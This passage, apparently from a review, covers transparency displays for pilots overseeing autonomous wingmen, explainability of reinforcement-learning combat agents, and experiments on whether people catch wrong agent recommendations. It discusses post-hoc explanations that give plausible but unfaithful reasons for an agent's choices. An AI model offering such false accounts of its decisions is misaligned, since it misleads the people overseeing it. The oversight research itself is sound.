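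A further problem is that the experiments add the levels in order, so they do not show what Level 3 would add without Level 2. Suppose that pilots judge 70 per cent of plans correctly with Level 1, 80 per cent with Levels 1 and 2, and 82 per cent with all three. These results suggest that the reasons in Level 2 help a lot and the forecasts in Level 3 hardly at all. But a display with Levels 1 and 3 might have scored 81 per cent, in which case the reasons would add almost nothing once pilots had the forecasts. It might equally have scored 71 per cent, and the three results cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

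Adding levels in order answers the narrower question of whether a designer who already shows the plan and the reasons should add a forecast. It also needs fewer participants than testing every combination of reasons, forecasts and uncertainty. Each can be present or absent, which makes eight combinations, though not all of them make sense. To find out whether people benefit from the content or merely look longer at a fuller screen, a researcher would need another display with an equal amount of unhelpful information.

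### Whether a learned controller has reasons

A harder objection concerns Level 2. A program built to Rao and Georgeff's design has stored beliefs, goals and plans that a display can show. Many recent air combat agents are instead trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually adjusts a neural network so that it chooses actions that earn more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) tabulates 22 such works, in settings from simple grids to detailed flight simulators.

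Such agents typically learn to estimate the value of taking action *a* in situation *s*:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The estimate may rank a turn north above a turn south without containing any statement such as "there is a radar to the south". Some of the surveyed agents also use networks with a memory, so an action may depend on something the sensors picked up earlier and no longer show.

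The information available to a transparency display depends on the agent's design. Some agents use a network that directly sets the ailerons, rudder, elevator and throttle, while others arrange several networks in a hierarchy. Lockheed Martin's team came second in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest of simulated dogfights, with a network that selected at each moment among others trained separately for aggressive flying, conservative flying and holding a position of advantage. Pierron and Lahire call the result "competitive and interpretable behaviour".

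"Interpretable" has a limited meaning here. A cockpit could show that the aggressive mode is on, but that is Level 1 information and doesn't explain why the network that selects modes chose it. The engineers also named the mode after the way they trained it, and the network may do something in that mode that a pilot would not call aggressive.

A design by Kuroswiski and co-workers goes further, because hand-written rules generate the candidate manoeuvres and a network evaluates them. A display could then accurately list the options and the rules behind them, but not why one option scored highest. Military designers could extend this idea by having a conventional planner choose routes and targets while a learned network only flies the manoeuvres. The pilot would then get the real reasons for the choice of routes and targets, which is the level at which pilots give orders, but not for each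 turn of the aircraft.

### Explanations made afterwards

When an agent's reasons cannot be read directly, engineers can try to derive an explanation from its behaviour or its estimates. An explanation is faithful if it describes what drove the decision. Suppose a wingman's training scenarios nearly always put threats to the south, and it has learned to turn north whatever its sensors detect. Software that looks for the nearest threat on the map may explain the turn as avoidance of a radar, which is plausible but false. Engineers can catch this, for example, by deleting the radar in a simulator and checking whether the wingman still turns. They can run that check thousands of times before a flight, but a pilot cannot run it in ten seconds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation could also make pilots more likely to accept a plan, whether it is good or bad.

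Some methods draw more directly on the agent's own calculations. *Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent* (2023) applies reward decomposition, in which engineers track each part of the reward separately. Q, the expected total reward for an action, can be split into the same parts because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values. The following figures are invented.

| Part of the reward | Turn towards the opponent | Climb away | Difference |
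|---|---|---|---|
| Firing position | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| Own safety | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Height and fuel | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | +1 |

The agent prefers to turn in, because the better firing position outweighs the loss of safety, height and fuel. A pilot who values safety more than the engineers did could see where to disagree. But the values are in reward points, which have no meaning outside the training program. The table also shows how the agent decided only if the agent chooses by comparing these values. In the popular actor–critic methods, one network chooses the action and another estimates its value, so the breakdown describes the second network's estimates and may not explain the first network's choice.

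The two Cranfield studies that use this method present it mainly as a tool for developers. The 2023 study describes use cases in which AI experts and others evaluate and debug an agent. *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat*, from 2024, uses the method to find the strengths and weaknesses of an agent's tactics across many situations. Pilots could learn about such strengths and weaknesses in training, much as Lyons proposed for the analytical model.

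### What researchers built in 2025 and 2026

In *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI*, Kar, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained an agent in a simple simulation made with a video game toolkit. The agent had to reach a target and either engage or evade an enemy, and it completed more than 80 per cent of its tasks. To explain its choices, they compared the rewards of the actions it took with those of alternatives over 1,000 episodes. This shows that one action had a higher reward than another, but a pilot would also want to know which feature of the situation caused the difference. They report no human participants.

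*Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics* (Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues, 2025) adapts several explanation techniques to simulated air combat between teams. It presents the results as an aid to strategic planning and military training, both of which allow far more time than a cockpit does. *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj and Schneider, 2025) describes a separate project that connects learned fighter agents to VR-Forces, a widely used defence simulator, so that people can fly with or against them in real time. This setup would be suitable for testing explanations on pilots.

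Teams of wingmen are harder to explain because two aircraft may turn together for different reasons. Engineers often train such agents with shared information, but in flight each acts on what it can observe. Boggess, Kraus and Feng, in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, say that most existing explanation methods do not handle this setting. They propose methods that summarize how the agents order their tasks and cooperate, and that answer users' questions. Their 2026 work covers learned agents in general, not aircraft.

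EASN's *European Initiative for Collaborative Air Combat Standardization* describes another approach, in which partners in a European project on collaborative air combat presented a way to extract decision trees from neural networks that plan paths for several agents. A decision tree is a chain of simple tests that a person can follow. If the tree replaces the network, its tests are the real reasons for the agents' decisions, although it may perform worse. If the network stays in control and the tree only imitates it, the explanation is wrong wherever the two disagree, and these may be the unusual situations where the pilot needs it most. The newsletter describes trust as the constant hurdle for such systems. Yet the same project helped fund the survey by Pierron and Lahire, whose list of open problems covers sensors, scenarios, communication and computing power, but not how to explain an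 agent to a pilot.

Published tests of these explanations with fighter pilots are hard to find, though air forces and their contractors may have run unpublished ones. Pilots have tested related tools. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), three Brazilian fighter pilots, with 933 flight hours on average, rated a language model's answers to questions about tactics from a standard manual and considered most of them adequate. But a manual explains what a good pilot would do, so a language model that used it to explain a learned wingman could give a textbook reason for a manoeuvre that the network chose on other grounds. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) studied pilots in live combat manoeuvres with simulated autonomy, but its aid helps pilots divide their attention and does not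 explain the agent.

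## Laboratory experiments that add the layers one at a time

One way to test the levels is to have an agent propose plans, some of them wrong, and see whether people catch more of the wrong ones as the display adds information. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) did this with the Army's planning agent in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. College students played an operator managing several kinds of uncrewed vehicle on base-defence missions.

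### Eight missions with each display

Before each mission, participants watched the vehicles' positions and status and received four messages, two of which mattered for the task. The agent then recommended Plan A as its first choice and Plan B as its second, and the participant picked one. Each participant did eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, Plan A was wrong because of something outside the agent's calculations, such as the commander's intent or a piece of intelligence. Like the pilot in the invented radar attack, the participant had information that the agent lacked. The information the agent displayed to support its plan was always accurate.

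According to Bhaskara, the L1 display showed participants only the basic plan. L1+2 added a text box and a sprocket-shaped chart, whose wedges showed by size and colour how speed, coverage, vehicle capabilities and other factors had counted. L1+2+3 also showed uncertainty, using a transparent wedge or vehicle icon and a line of text such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

A participant who always accepted Plan A would have been right in five of the eight missions, or 62.5 per cent. The hit and correct rejection rates in the next table come from Bhaskara's review. The L1 rates are the L1+2 rates minus the gains that Bhaskara reports. The other columns are approximate because they are calculated from these averages, whereas researchers normally calculate sensitivity for each person separately.

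| Display | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | All decisions correct | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 76% | 55% | 68% | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| L1+2 | 87% | 67% | 80% | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| L1+2+3 | 89% | 81% | 86% | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| Accepting every Plan A | 100% | 0% | 62.5% | 0 | – |

With the plan alone, participants did only about six points better than someone who never looked at it. Adding the reasons significantly improved both the hit rate and the correct rejection rate. Adding the uncertainty information raised the correct rejection rate by another 14 points, but the two-point difference in hit rate was not significant. Bias hardly changed, so participants were getting better at telling good plans from bad ones, not simply becoming more cautious or more agreeable.

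The correct rejection rates are coarse, however. Each participant saw only three wrong plans with each display, so an individual's rate could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent.

The students rated their trust separately for how the agent analysed information and for how it suggested decisions. Trust in the analysis did not differ between displays, which Mercado and colleagues had expected because the supporting information was always accurate. Trust in the suggestions was higher with L1+2+3 than with L1, and L1+2 did not differ from either. The agent was wrong equally often with all three displays, so the higher trust was not an improvement in itself. It did no visible harm here, because the students were also better at rejecting the agent's mistakes.

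Workload stayed the same on the NASA-TLX and on objective measures, and response time did not increase. Participants rated both fuller displays as more usable than the plain one, with no difference between the two. Mercado and colleagues concluded that, unlike in previous research, transparency had improved performance without increasing workload or response time.

### The replication and its slower answers

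A second Army experiment repeated the task with most of the transparency information moved below the map, as text and a sliding bar. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, again found that participants performed better and calibrated their trust better with more information, and that perceived workload did not increase significantly. But this time participants took longer to respond.

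Accounts of the experiment differ on what the three displays contained. According to the paper's abstract, the first showed basic information, the second added reasoning, and the third added uncertainty. But *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the Army's 2018 review, describes the first as L1+2, the second as adding a projection, and the third as adding uncertainty. Jessie Chen co-wrote both papers.

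Bhaskara's description of an earlier report of the work, from 2016, agrees with the Army review and is more detailed. The reasons included which aircraft was fastest. The projection added the chances of success on time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage, and a sentence about which vehicle should arrive first. The uncertainty statement identified something the agent did not know, such as how long a search would take, and the assumption it had made instead, such as that the search would be quick.

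The detailed descriptions are probably more reliable than the abstract. If they are right, Stowers and colleagues separated uncertainty from projection but had no plan-only display, so they could not test what the reasons added. The projection, the uncertainty or both would then have lengthened response times. If the abstract is right, the reasons could also have slowed people down. Stowers and colleagues describe the slowdown as small and attribute it to the time needed to process more information.

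According to the Army review, performance was best with the fullest display. According to Bhaskara, hit rates in the 2016 report were lowest with the reasons-only display and highest with uncertainty, but the report gave no significance tests. Its usability scores were highest with the projection and lowest once uncertainty was added, so people may have liked the most helpful display least. Trust in the agent's ability to analyse information rose in this experiment, whereas trust in the agent's suggestions rose in Mercado's. The results of the two experiments agree on performance and workload, but differ on response time and which kind of trust changes.

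Such information might help by giving operators an assumption to check, as the two-part uncertainty statement does. An operator who reads that the agent assumes a quick search can compare that assumption with the messages. A bare percentage doesn't allow this comparison, but neither Army experiment tested the statement against a percentage.

### A result in the opposite direction

In 2021 Adella Bhaskara and colleagues published an experiment on managing several uncrewed vehicles. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), more transparency in that experiment made participants more biased towards the automation, lowered their correct rejection rate and reduced their sensitivity. Shayne Loft worked on both experiments. The 2021 experiment is probably also the Australian one behind the warning about Level 3 in Chen's slides.

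A systematic review seems to report the opposite. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reports that transparency improved decision accuracy in a study with an agent called "the Recommender", which is also Loft and colleagues' name for their decision aid. If this is the same experiment, both accounts could still be right, because overall accuracy can rise while sensitivity falls.

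Suppose an agent is right 75 times in 100, and a fuller display raises the hit rate from 75 to 90 per cent but lowers the correct rejection rate from 75 to 50 per cent. Overall accuracy rises from 75 to 80 per cent, but sensitivity falls slightly, from 1.35 to 1.28, and people accept twice as many bad plans.

A later experiment from the same line of research had results between those of the earlier ones. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, compared medium with high transparency and told participants in advance how reliable the agent was. High transparency raised the hit rate from 0.88 to 0.94 but did not significantly change the correct rejection rate. With medium transparency, participants accepted less correct advice from the less reliable agent than from the more reliable one, and high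 transparency removed this difference. Misuse remained, since even with high transparency, participants using the more reliable agent rejected less of its wrong advice than those using the less reliable one. Tatasciore and colleagues relay the explanation that participants may not have examined the information closely when they believed the agent was reliable.

The table compares the two Army experiments with the 2021 one. Its description of Stowers's displays comes from the Army review. A dash means the cited accounts give no separate result for that step or measure.

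| What changed | Mercado and colleagues | Stowers and colleagues | Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons added to the plan | Hits up 11 points, correct rejections up 12 | Not tested | – |
| Projection added | Not tested separately | – | – |
| Uncertainty added | Hits up 2 points (not significant), correct rejections up 14 | Best performance of the three displays | – |
| Judgement, more transparency against less | More hits and more correct rejections | Better performance and calibration | More bias, fewer correct rejections, poorer sensitivity |
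| Trust | Higher for the agent's suggestions | Higher for the agent's analysis | – |
| Workload | No change | No significant change | – |
| Response time | No change | Longer | – |

Mercado's participants never saw a forecast without uncertainty, according to Bhaskara, and the accounts of Stowers's experiment include no separate figure for the forecast. The support for Level 3 in these experiments is therefore mostly support for showing uncertainty. There is no clear result for the forecast alone, which a hurried pilot might want most.

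### Uncertainty about the inputs, or confidence in the answer

If uncertainty information was what helped Mercado's students reject bad plans, a simple label showing how confident the agent is might help as much with less reading. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 131 undergraduates, who averaged about 20 years old and received course credit and up to 30 Australian dollars. On each of 200 missions, they had up to 25 seconds to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send, and they had no other task.

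The right choice depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover the vehicle, and the importance of each changed from mission to mission. Symbols on the map marked conditions, such as rain, that raised or lowered a vehicle's scores if they were on its path. An agent recommended one vehicle as Plan A and was right 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked one of these conditions, miscalculated its effect, or both.

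The plain display, roughly Level 1, showed which factors the agent treated as most important. The full display, roughly all three levels, also showed which vehicle the agent rated better on each factor and how each condition had changed the scores. If the agent had failed to account for the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph, so participants could find the mistake by comparing the graph with the map. In a tenth of the cases where the advice was correct, the agent made an error that did not affect the advice, so that participants could not reject every plan with a visible error.

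About half the participants also saw a confidence label. They had learned in training that "highly confident" meant 90 per cent and "somewhat confident" meant 60 per cent, and the labels were accurate. The first two columns of figures compare the displays for all participants, and the last two compare missions by label for those who saw one.

| Measure | Plain display | Full display | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
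|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

The full display improved sensitivity. Participants were also a second faster, rated their workload slightly lower, trusted the agent more and found the system more usable. But sensitivity improved only because they accepted more good advice. They still accepted more than a quarter of the bad advice, although the full display contained the evidence against it. Because the experiment compared roughly Level 1 with all three levels together, it cannot show whether the reasons, the projected effects or both helped.

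The students also did 20 practice missions without the agent, and got about 83 per cent of them right in roughly 14 seconds each. With the agent, about 82 or 83 per cent of their decisions were correct on the plain display, and about 86 or 87 per cent on the full display. So the advice alone seems to have saved time without making them more accurate. The comparison is rough, because there were few practice missions and they always came first.

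Showing one group confidence labels made no overall difference to any measure, but participants did respond to the labels. When the agent was only somewhat confident, they took longer and rejected more advice, both good and bad. When it was highly confident, they accepted more of both. Sensitivity was about the same in the two cases, so the labels changed how readily participants agreed without helping them see which plans were wrong. The full display did not change this pattern.

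Tatasciore and colleagues found no sign that the full display helped most on low-confidence missions. They had thought it might, because low confidence could prompt participants to inspect the reasons more closely.

The most harmful errors may be those the agent makes with high confidence. Each block of 100 missions had only five of these, but participants accepted more than a third of them. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that confidence information becomes a problem when the agent has missed relevant information or has no access to it. In the radar example, a label based only on what the agent knew could have been "highly confident" for the plan that would have arrived too late.

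This may explain why uncertainty helped in the Army experiments. "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" concerns one input, so the operator knows what to check. A label on the whole recommendation gives the chance of an error but not where the error is. Tatasciore and colleagues draw the same distinction between inputs and outputs. However, no experiment here compares the two directly, and the agents also failed in different ways. Mercado's agent lacked outside information, whereas the Australian one made mistakes that were visible on its own graph.

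Confidence labels can work better if low confidence usually means that the advice is wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment in which McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots an aid for dealing with in-flight icing and showed them how confident it was. These pilots were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. The aid was right 89 per cent of the time when it reported high confidence and only 25 per cent when it reported low confidence. Some pilots therefore rejected all low-confidence advice, which worked well in that experiment. With a "somewhat confident" agent that is right 60 per cent of the time, the same rule would reject more correct advice than wrong advice.

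### Showing the situation instead of the agent's reasons

In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) tested another kind of transparency, which showed people the situation but not the agent's reasoning. Online participants in the United States, 90 in each of two phases, played a commander orbiting Mars who had to approve or abort a probe's landing trajectory. They needed no prior experience and had no time limit.

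Some participants went straight to six charts describing the trajectory. Others first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms and the planned entry angle, and some of them also had to answer a question about each. All participants made their own decision, learned whether the computer agreed and could then change their minds. The computer was always right in the first phase. In the second, it was right 60 per cent of the time and failed under particular weather conditions, which participants were not told about.

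When the computer was reliable, participants who had seen the situation typically agreed with it 80 to 95 per cent of the time before they knew its view, compared with 60 to 85 per cent for those who had not. After the computer revealed its view, all groups agreed with it about 90 per cent of the time, because the participants who had not seen the situation deferred to the computer.

With the unreliable computer, the information about the situation significantly reduced agreement with wrong decisions, although even the best-informed participants still agreed with roughly 40 per cent of them. The effect on agreement across all decisions, right and wrong, was not significant.

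In both phases, however, participants with the extra information reported more effort and mental demand. Marking each chart as good, bad or uncertain also tended to increase mental demand and frustration, and had no significant effect on agreement. Srivastava and colleagues judge the added workload to be modest compared with the benefit. But participants had no time limit and could handle the extra effort by taking longer, whereas a pilot with ten seconds would have to give up something else.

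Part of this protection may also come from knowing the weather, a fact that the decision required, rather than from transparency. The computer failed in certain weather, and people who never saw the weather could not discover the pattern. Knowing it would help whether or not a computer gave advice. The result still matters for pilots because a separate source of information can expose an agent's error when the agent's own explanation cannot.

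### What choosing between two plans leaves out

In all the vehicle experiments, adding levels also made the screen busier, but the amount of text may matter less than it appears to. Bhaskara and the Army review describe another Army experiment, in which Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy. Giving a short reason for changing the route, such as dense fog, reduced wrong acceptances. Adding only the age of the report brought them back to about the level seen with no reason. The Army researchers suspect that participants did not know how to interpret the report's age, so a few ambiguous words can apparently undo the benefit of a good explanation.

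The order in which people use the displays can also affect the results. In Mercado's experiment and the 2024 one, every participant used every display. This removes differences between people from the comparison, but someone who has learned from the full display how the agent weighs its options may still use that knowledge with the plain one. The plain display could then look better than it would if participants had never seen the agent's reasons. Tatasciore and colleagues varied which display came first, which balances the effect of practice but does not necessarily remove this carry-over.

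In the 2024 experiment, Plan B was always right when Plan A was wrong, so a participant who distrusted the recommendation had the correct alternative on the screen. The experiment therefore could not measure the error in the last row of the Army's table of outcomes, in which a pilot replaces one bad plan with another.

The agents in these experiments were also wrong in between a quarter and 40 per cent of cases, apart from the computer in the first Mars phase. An air force is unlikely to field an agent that is wrong so often, and people who seldom see an error may look at the agent's reasons less carefully, as Gegoff's result for the more reliable agent suggests. Participants in the 2024 experiment also learned after every mission whether they and the agent had been right, which gave them 200 chances to adjust. A pilot may not find out until the debriefing, or may never find out.

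Results from novices may overstate or understate how much the displays would help pilots. A fighter pilot could recognise a bad route without any explanation, or quickly read a cluttered symbol that a student has to puzzle out. Tatasciore and colleagues also note that experts often supervise automation continuously instead of responding to separate proposals. The students risked losing only part of a small payment. None of these experiments included fear, fatigue or physical strain, which could all change how much of a display a pilot reads.

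Participants also had more time than a pilot may have. Even with the full display and no other tasks, the Australian students took an average of 10.7 seconds to reach a correct decision, while the pilot in the radar example had ten seconds.

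## Laboratory experiments on watching over a moving robot or an automated process

A pilot supervising an autonomous wingman usually has to notice when something is going wrong in flight, and seldom has to choose between two plans, as participants did in the plan-choice experiments. In a few experiments closer to this task, people watched a robot follow its route, approved or refused detours while busy with other work, or supervised the automation of a nuclear power plant.

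### A robot the participants could only watch

The squad robot in the Army's 2014 report became the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated ground vehicle. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested three versions of its display on 45 college students, with 15 students assigned to each. The students watched an icon of the vehicle move along a fixed path in six scenarios.

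The L1 display showed the present condition of the vehicle's sensors, battery, mechanical parts and radio, each as a green, yellow or red icon. L1+2 added coloured zones to the map. Red zones meant possible enemy shelling, radio jamming or difficult ground, and green zones meant fire support from friendly units, clear communication or easy ground. L1+2+3 also varied the zones' opacity to show which were uncertain, and added a second set of icons predicting the vehicle's condition at the end of the route.

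The students answered eight questions about the vehicle three times in each scenario. They rated their workload during and after each scenario and filled in trust questionnaires before and after the session.

| Measure | L1 | L1+2 | L1+2+3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on four questions that every group could answer | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Score on why the vehicle's condition had worsened | 31% | 86% | 79% |
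| Trust before and after (scale from 11 to 77) | 54.6, 52.7 | 57.2, 60.7 | 61.5, 60.1 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 38 | 37 | 41 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 66 | 78 | 70 |
| Students who named the zones as useful | – | 11 of 15 | 3 of 15 |

On the four questions that all groups could answer, awareness was nearly the same with every display. A combined statistical test showed a difference between the groups, but follow-up comparisons on the individual questions did not. The large gap in the second row of the table arose because the L1 display did not show the zones, so its users could not have known why the battery had run down. Boyce and colleagues rightly left such questions out when they compared all three groups.

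Trust rose only in the L1+2 group. The overall pattern was only just significant, but the differences between particular groups were not, and a second questionnaire given before and after showed no such effect. Workload and usability did not differ significantly either. The students could not override the robot or rely on it for anything, so their trust scores cannot be compared with their behaviour.

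The students' answers to an open question about which parts of the display had helped may be the most useful result for a display designer. With L1+2, most students named the zones. With L1+2+3, most named the icons of the vehicle's present condition, only three mentioned the zones, which were still on the screen, and nobody named the predicted-condition icons or the marks of uncertainty. Boyce and colleagues suggest that the two sets of icons looked too similar. They also think the experiment is better treated as a pilot study because the groups were so small.

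Anthony Selkowitz led a larger experiment, which he published with Shan Lakhmani and Jessie Chen in 2017. Sixty participants watched the robot while also looking out for threats in a virtual scene. The experiment compared four displays, because uncertainty was now added in a separate step after the predictions. Participants were more aware of the robot and trusted it more when the display covered more of the SAT levels, and their workload did not differ. This is better evidence than the pilot that a supervisor can take in the extra information while doing something else. But the experiment measured awareness, confidence, trust, mental processing, workload and usability, none of which shows whether a participant would have stopped the robot from making a mistake.

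### A convoy, an agent and a commander

*Agent Reasoning Transparency*, an Army report by Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), describes two experiments in which participants made decisions while the vehicles were moving. In each experiment, run between 2014 and 2016, 60 people from a university's volunteer pool, with an average age of 21, guided a convoy through a simulated city. Wright had already described both experiments in her doctoral dissertation, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (2016), so the two documents are not separate evidence.

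Each participant rode in one vehicle and supervised two uncrewed ones, a drone and a ground robot. On each of three half-hour missions, participants searched the camera images for threats, answered 18 questions from a commander and read messages that arrived about every 30 seconds, some of them meant for other units. Six times per mission, an agent called RoboLeader recommended a detour around a hazard marked on the map.

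Two of RoboLeader's six detours were mistakes, so it was right two-thirds of the time. A participant could catch the mistakes by paying attention to the commander's messages, which confirmed some hazards and reported that others had cleared. Participants had all the information they needed to choose correctly without RoboLeader.

Twenty people used each of the three displays. One showed only the recommendation, another added a reason such as dense fog, and the third also gave the age of the report behind them, such as one, four or six hours.

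Participants who saw only the recommendation accepted an average of 3.3 of the six wrong detours. Those who also saw the reason accepted 1.1, and those who saw the reason and the report's age accepted 2.7. The drop from 3.3 to 1.1 and the rise from 1.1 to 2.7 were both statistically significant. Individuals differed a great deal. Eight people accepted all six wrong detours, and six of those eight had seen no reasons.

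The reason for the recommendation probably helped because, like the uncertainty statements in the plan-choice experiments, it gave participants a fact they could check. Without the reason, participants have to work out which hazard prompted the recommendation before looking for information about it.

Wright and colleagues call the wrong acceptances complacent behaviour, meaning that people let the agent decide without checking. Some participants may have sensibly accepted a pointless detour because they thought it did no harm, since the experimenters had told them that the detour was at least as safe as the original road. A pilot will rarely have such a guarantee about a wingman's new route.

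People who saw only the reason caught the most mistakes but gave RoboLeader the lowest trust scores, averaging 54 out of 84. The average was 59 for people who saw no reason and 62 for those who saw both the reason and the report's age. Only the difference between 54 and 62 was significant. In Mercado's experiment, by contrast, the students who saw the most information both caught more errors and trusted the agent's suggestions more. A designer who had only the trust scores from the convoy experiment would have chosen the display with the report's age, although people using it accepted more than twice as many wrong detours as those who saw only the reason.

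Overall workload ratings, eye measurements and the number of threats that participants found in the camera pictures did not differ between the displays. Participants who saw the reason raised fewer false alarms about threats.

### The same convoy with more on the map

In the second experiment, Wright and colleagues also marked hazards on the proposed detour, so participants could compare the two roads themselves. The agent's messages were longer and explained every hazard on both roads, including how much weight the agent had given to each.

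In the second experiment, the reasons made little difference. Participants accepted on average 1.0 of the six wrong detours with the recommendation alone, 0.9 with the reasons and 1.5 with the reports' age, and these differences were not significant. Wrong acceptances were already rare without reasons, which may mean that a good map does the same job as an explanation. However, participants also rejected between three and four of the 12 correct detours, compared with about one in the first experiment, which complicates that interpretation.

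The table below combines both errors. The rates, sensitivity and bias are approximate because they come from the group averages that Wright and colleagues report.

| Display | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: recommendation only | 93% | 46% | 1.4 | −0.8 | 7.6 s |
| First experiment: with reason | 91% | 81% | 2.2 | −0.2 | 7.5 s |
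| First experiment: with reason and age | 94% | 56% | 1.7 | −0.7 | 8.1 s |
| Second experiment: recommendation only | 69% | 83% | 1.5 | 0.2 | 10.9 s |
| Second experiment: with reasons | 68% | 85% | 1.5 | 0.3 | 12.5 s |
| Second experiment: with reasons and age | 74% | 75% | 1.3 | 0.0 | 12.5 s |

When the agent gave only its recommendation, the richer map nearly doubled the correct rejection rate but hardly changed sensitivity, the participants' ability to tell good detours from bad. Participants had shifted from leaning towards agreement to leaning slightly towards refusal. Wright and colleagues suspected something similar, pointing out that hazards on the proposed road gave participants more reasons to reject it, so the low number of wrong acceptances is not very informative on its own.

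The sparse map with a one-line reason was the best combination across both experiments. The comparison between experiments is limited because different people took part, and the map and the agent's messages changed together. Nobody tested the rich map with the one-line reason. Still, the result goes against the idea that operators who know more about the surroundings always judge an agent better.

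### How extra information did harm

Wright and colleagues think the report's age was ambiguous because they had told participants what the figure meant but not how to use it. Participants might take an old report to mean that the fog had cleared. A recent one might reassure them that the agent was up to date, even when the commander had reported that the hazard was over. People who cannot interpret a figure may assume that the agent knows better.

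Some of the ratings fit this account. In the first experiment, participants who saw the age reported less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only the reason, and they scored higher on questions about their surroundings. Wright and colleagues interpret this as attention moving away from the choice of route. If so, a relaxed operator with good knowledge of the scene may have stopped checking the agent, and neither a workload questionnaire nor an awareness test would detect this.

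In the second experiment, participants who saw the age as well as the reasons may have done worse on their other task. They found about 40 threats in the camera pictures, compared with 48 for those who saw only the reasons, a difference at the edge of significance. Wright and colleagues think the participants may have been overwhelmed. The experiment found no significant effect on detour decisions, so measuring those alone would have missed the possible decline in threat detection.

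People also differed in whether the reasons helped them. Before the second experiment, participants completed a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation, which estimates how prone a person is to complacency. High and low scorers caught about as many wrong detours when the display gave no reasons, but low scorers caught more when it did. Explanations may mainly help people who would have checked anyway, but only five of the 20 people with the reason-only display were low scorers, which is too few to be sure.

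The decision times also need careful interpretation, because participants lost nothing by thinking for longer. They had 15 seconds to acknowledge a recommendation, which all of them did, and the simulation then paused until they answered. With the full reasons, they took 12.5 seconds on average to decide, again longer than the pilot in the invented radar attack had. The convoy would also have stayed on its original road if a participant had not acknowledged the message. By contrast, if a wingman carries on with its manoeuvre unless the pilot objects, a pilot who reads slowly accepts the plan without meaning to.

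### A robot that explains itself in sentences

RoboLeader displayed its reasons as lines of text, and reading takes a supervisor's attention away from watching. In a study for the Air Force Research Laboratory, published in 2020, Svyatoslav Guznov, Joseph Lyons and colleagues had participants supervise a robot while also reading its written explanations of its behaviour.

A supervisor can take in a coloured zone on a map while watching the robot, but must look away to read a sentence. Adults read silently at roughly four words a second. An eight-word reason, about the length of those in Wright's first experiment, takes two seconds to read. A 30-word explanation, which might cover the hazards on two roads and the weight of each, takes seven or eight. In that time a wingman flying at 250 metres per second covers nearly two kilometres, so the manoeuvre may be over before the supervisor finishes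 reading about it.

Each message takes up more than its reading time, because the supervisor also has to notice it, look away, find the right line, and look back to see what has changed. If the robot sends messages for routine actions too, the supervisor has to go through these steps each time and may learn to ignore the messages, including the one that matters. A robot that explains only its departures from the plan would interrupt less, but its software would have to recognise which departures the supervisor would want to know about.

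### Licensed operators in a nuclear control room

The participants in the experiments so far were mostly students with at most an hour or two of training. In a 2021 paper in *Human Factors*, Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson reported three simulator experiments with licensed nuclear power plant operators. Like pilots, these operators have long training and watch over automation that works correctly nearly all the time.

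Skraaning and Jamieson tried control-room displays meant to show operators directly what the automation was responsible for, what it was trying to achieve and what effect it was having. They did this with two kinds of automation. One kind controls single components, for example by opening and closing a valve to hold the water in a tank at a set level. The other was an agent that ran the whole plant, coordinating many components to carry out a larger operation.

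For the components, the researchers built the information into the displays operators already used, and the operators performed better. For the plant-wide agent, they provided separate displays of what the agent was doing. These did not improve performance, and operators became worse at detecting problems.

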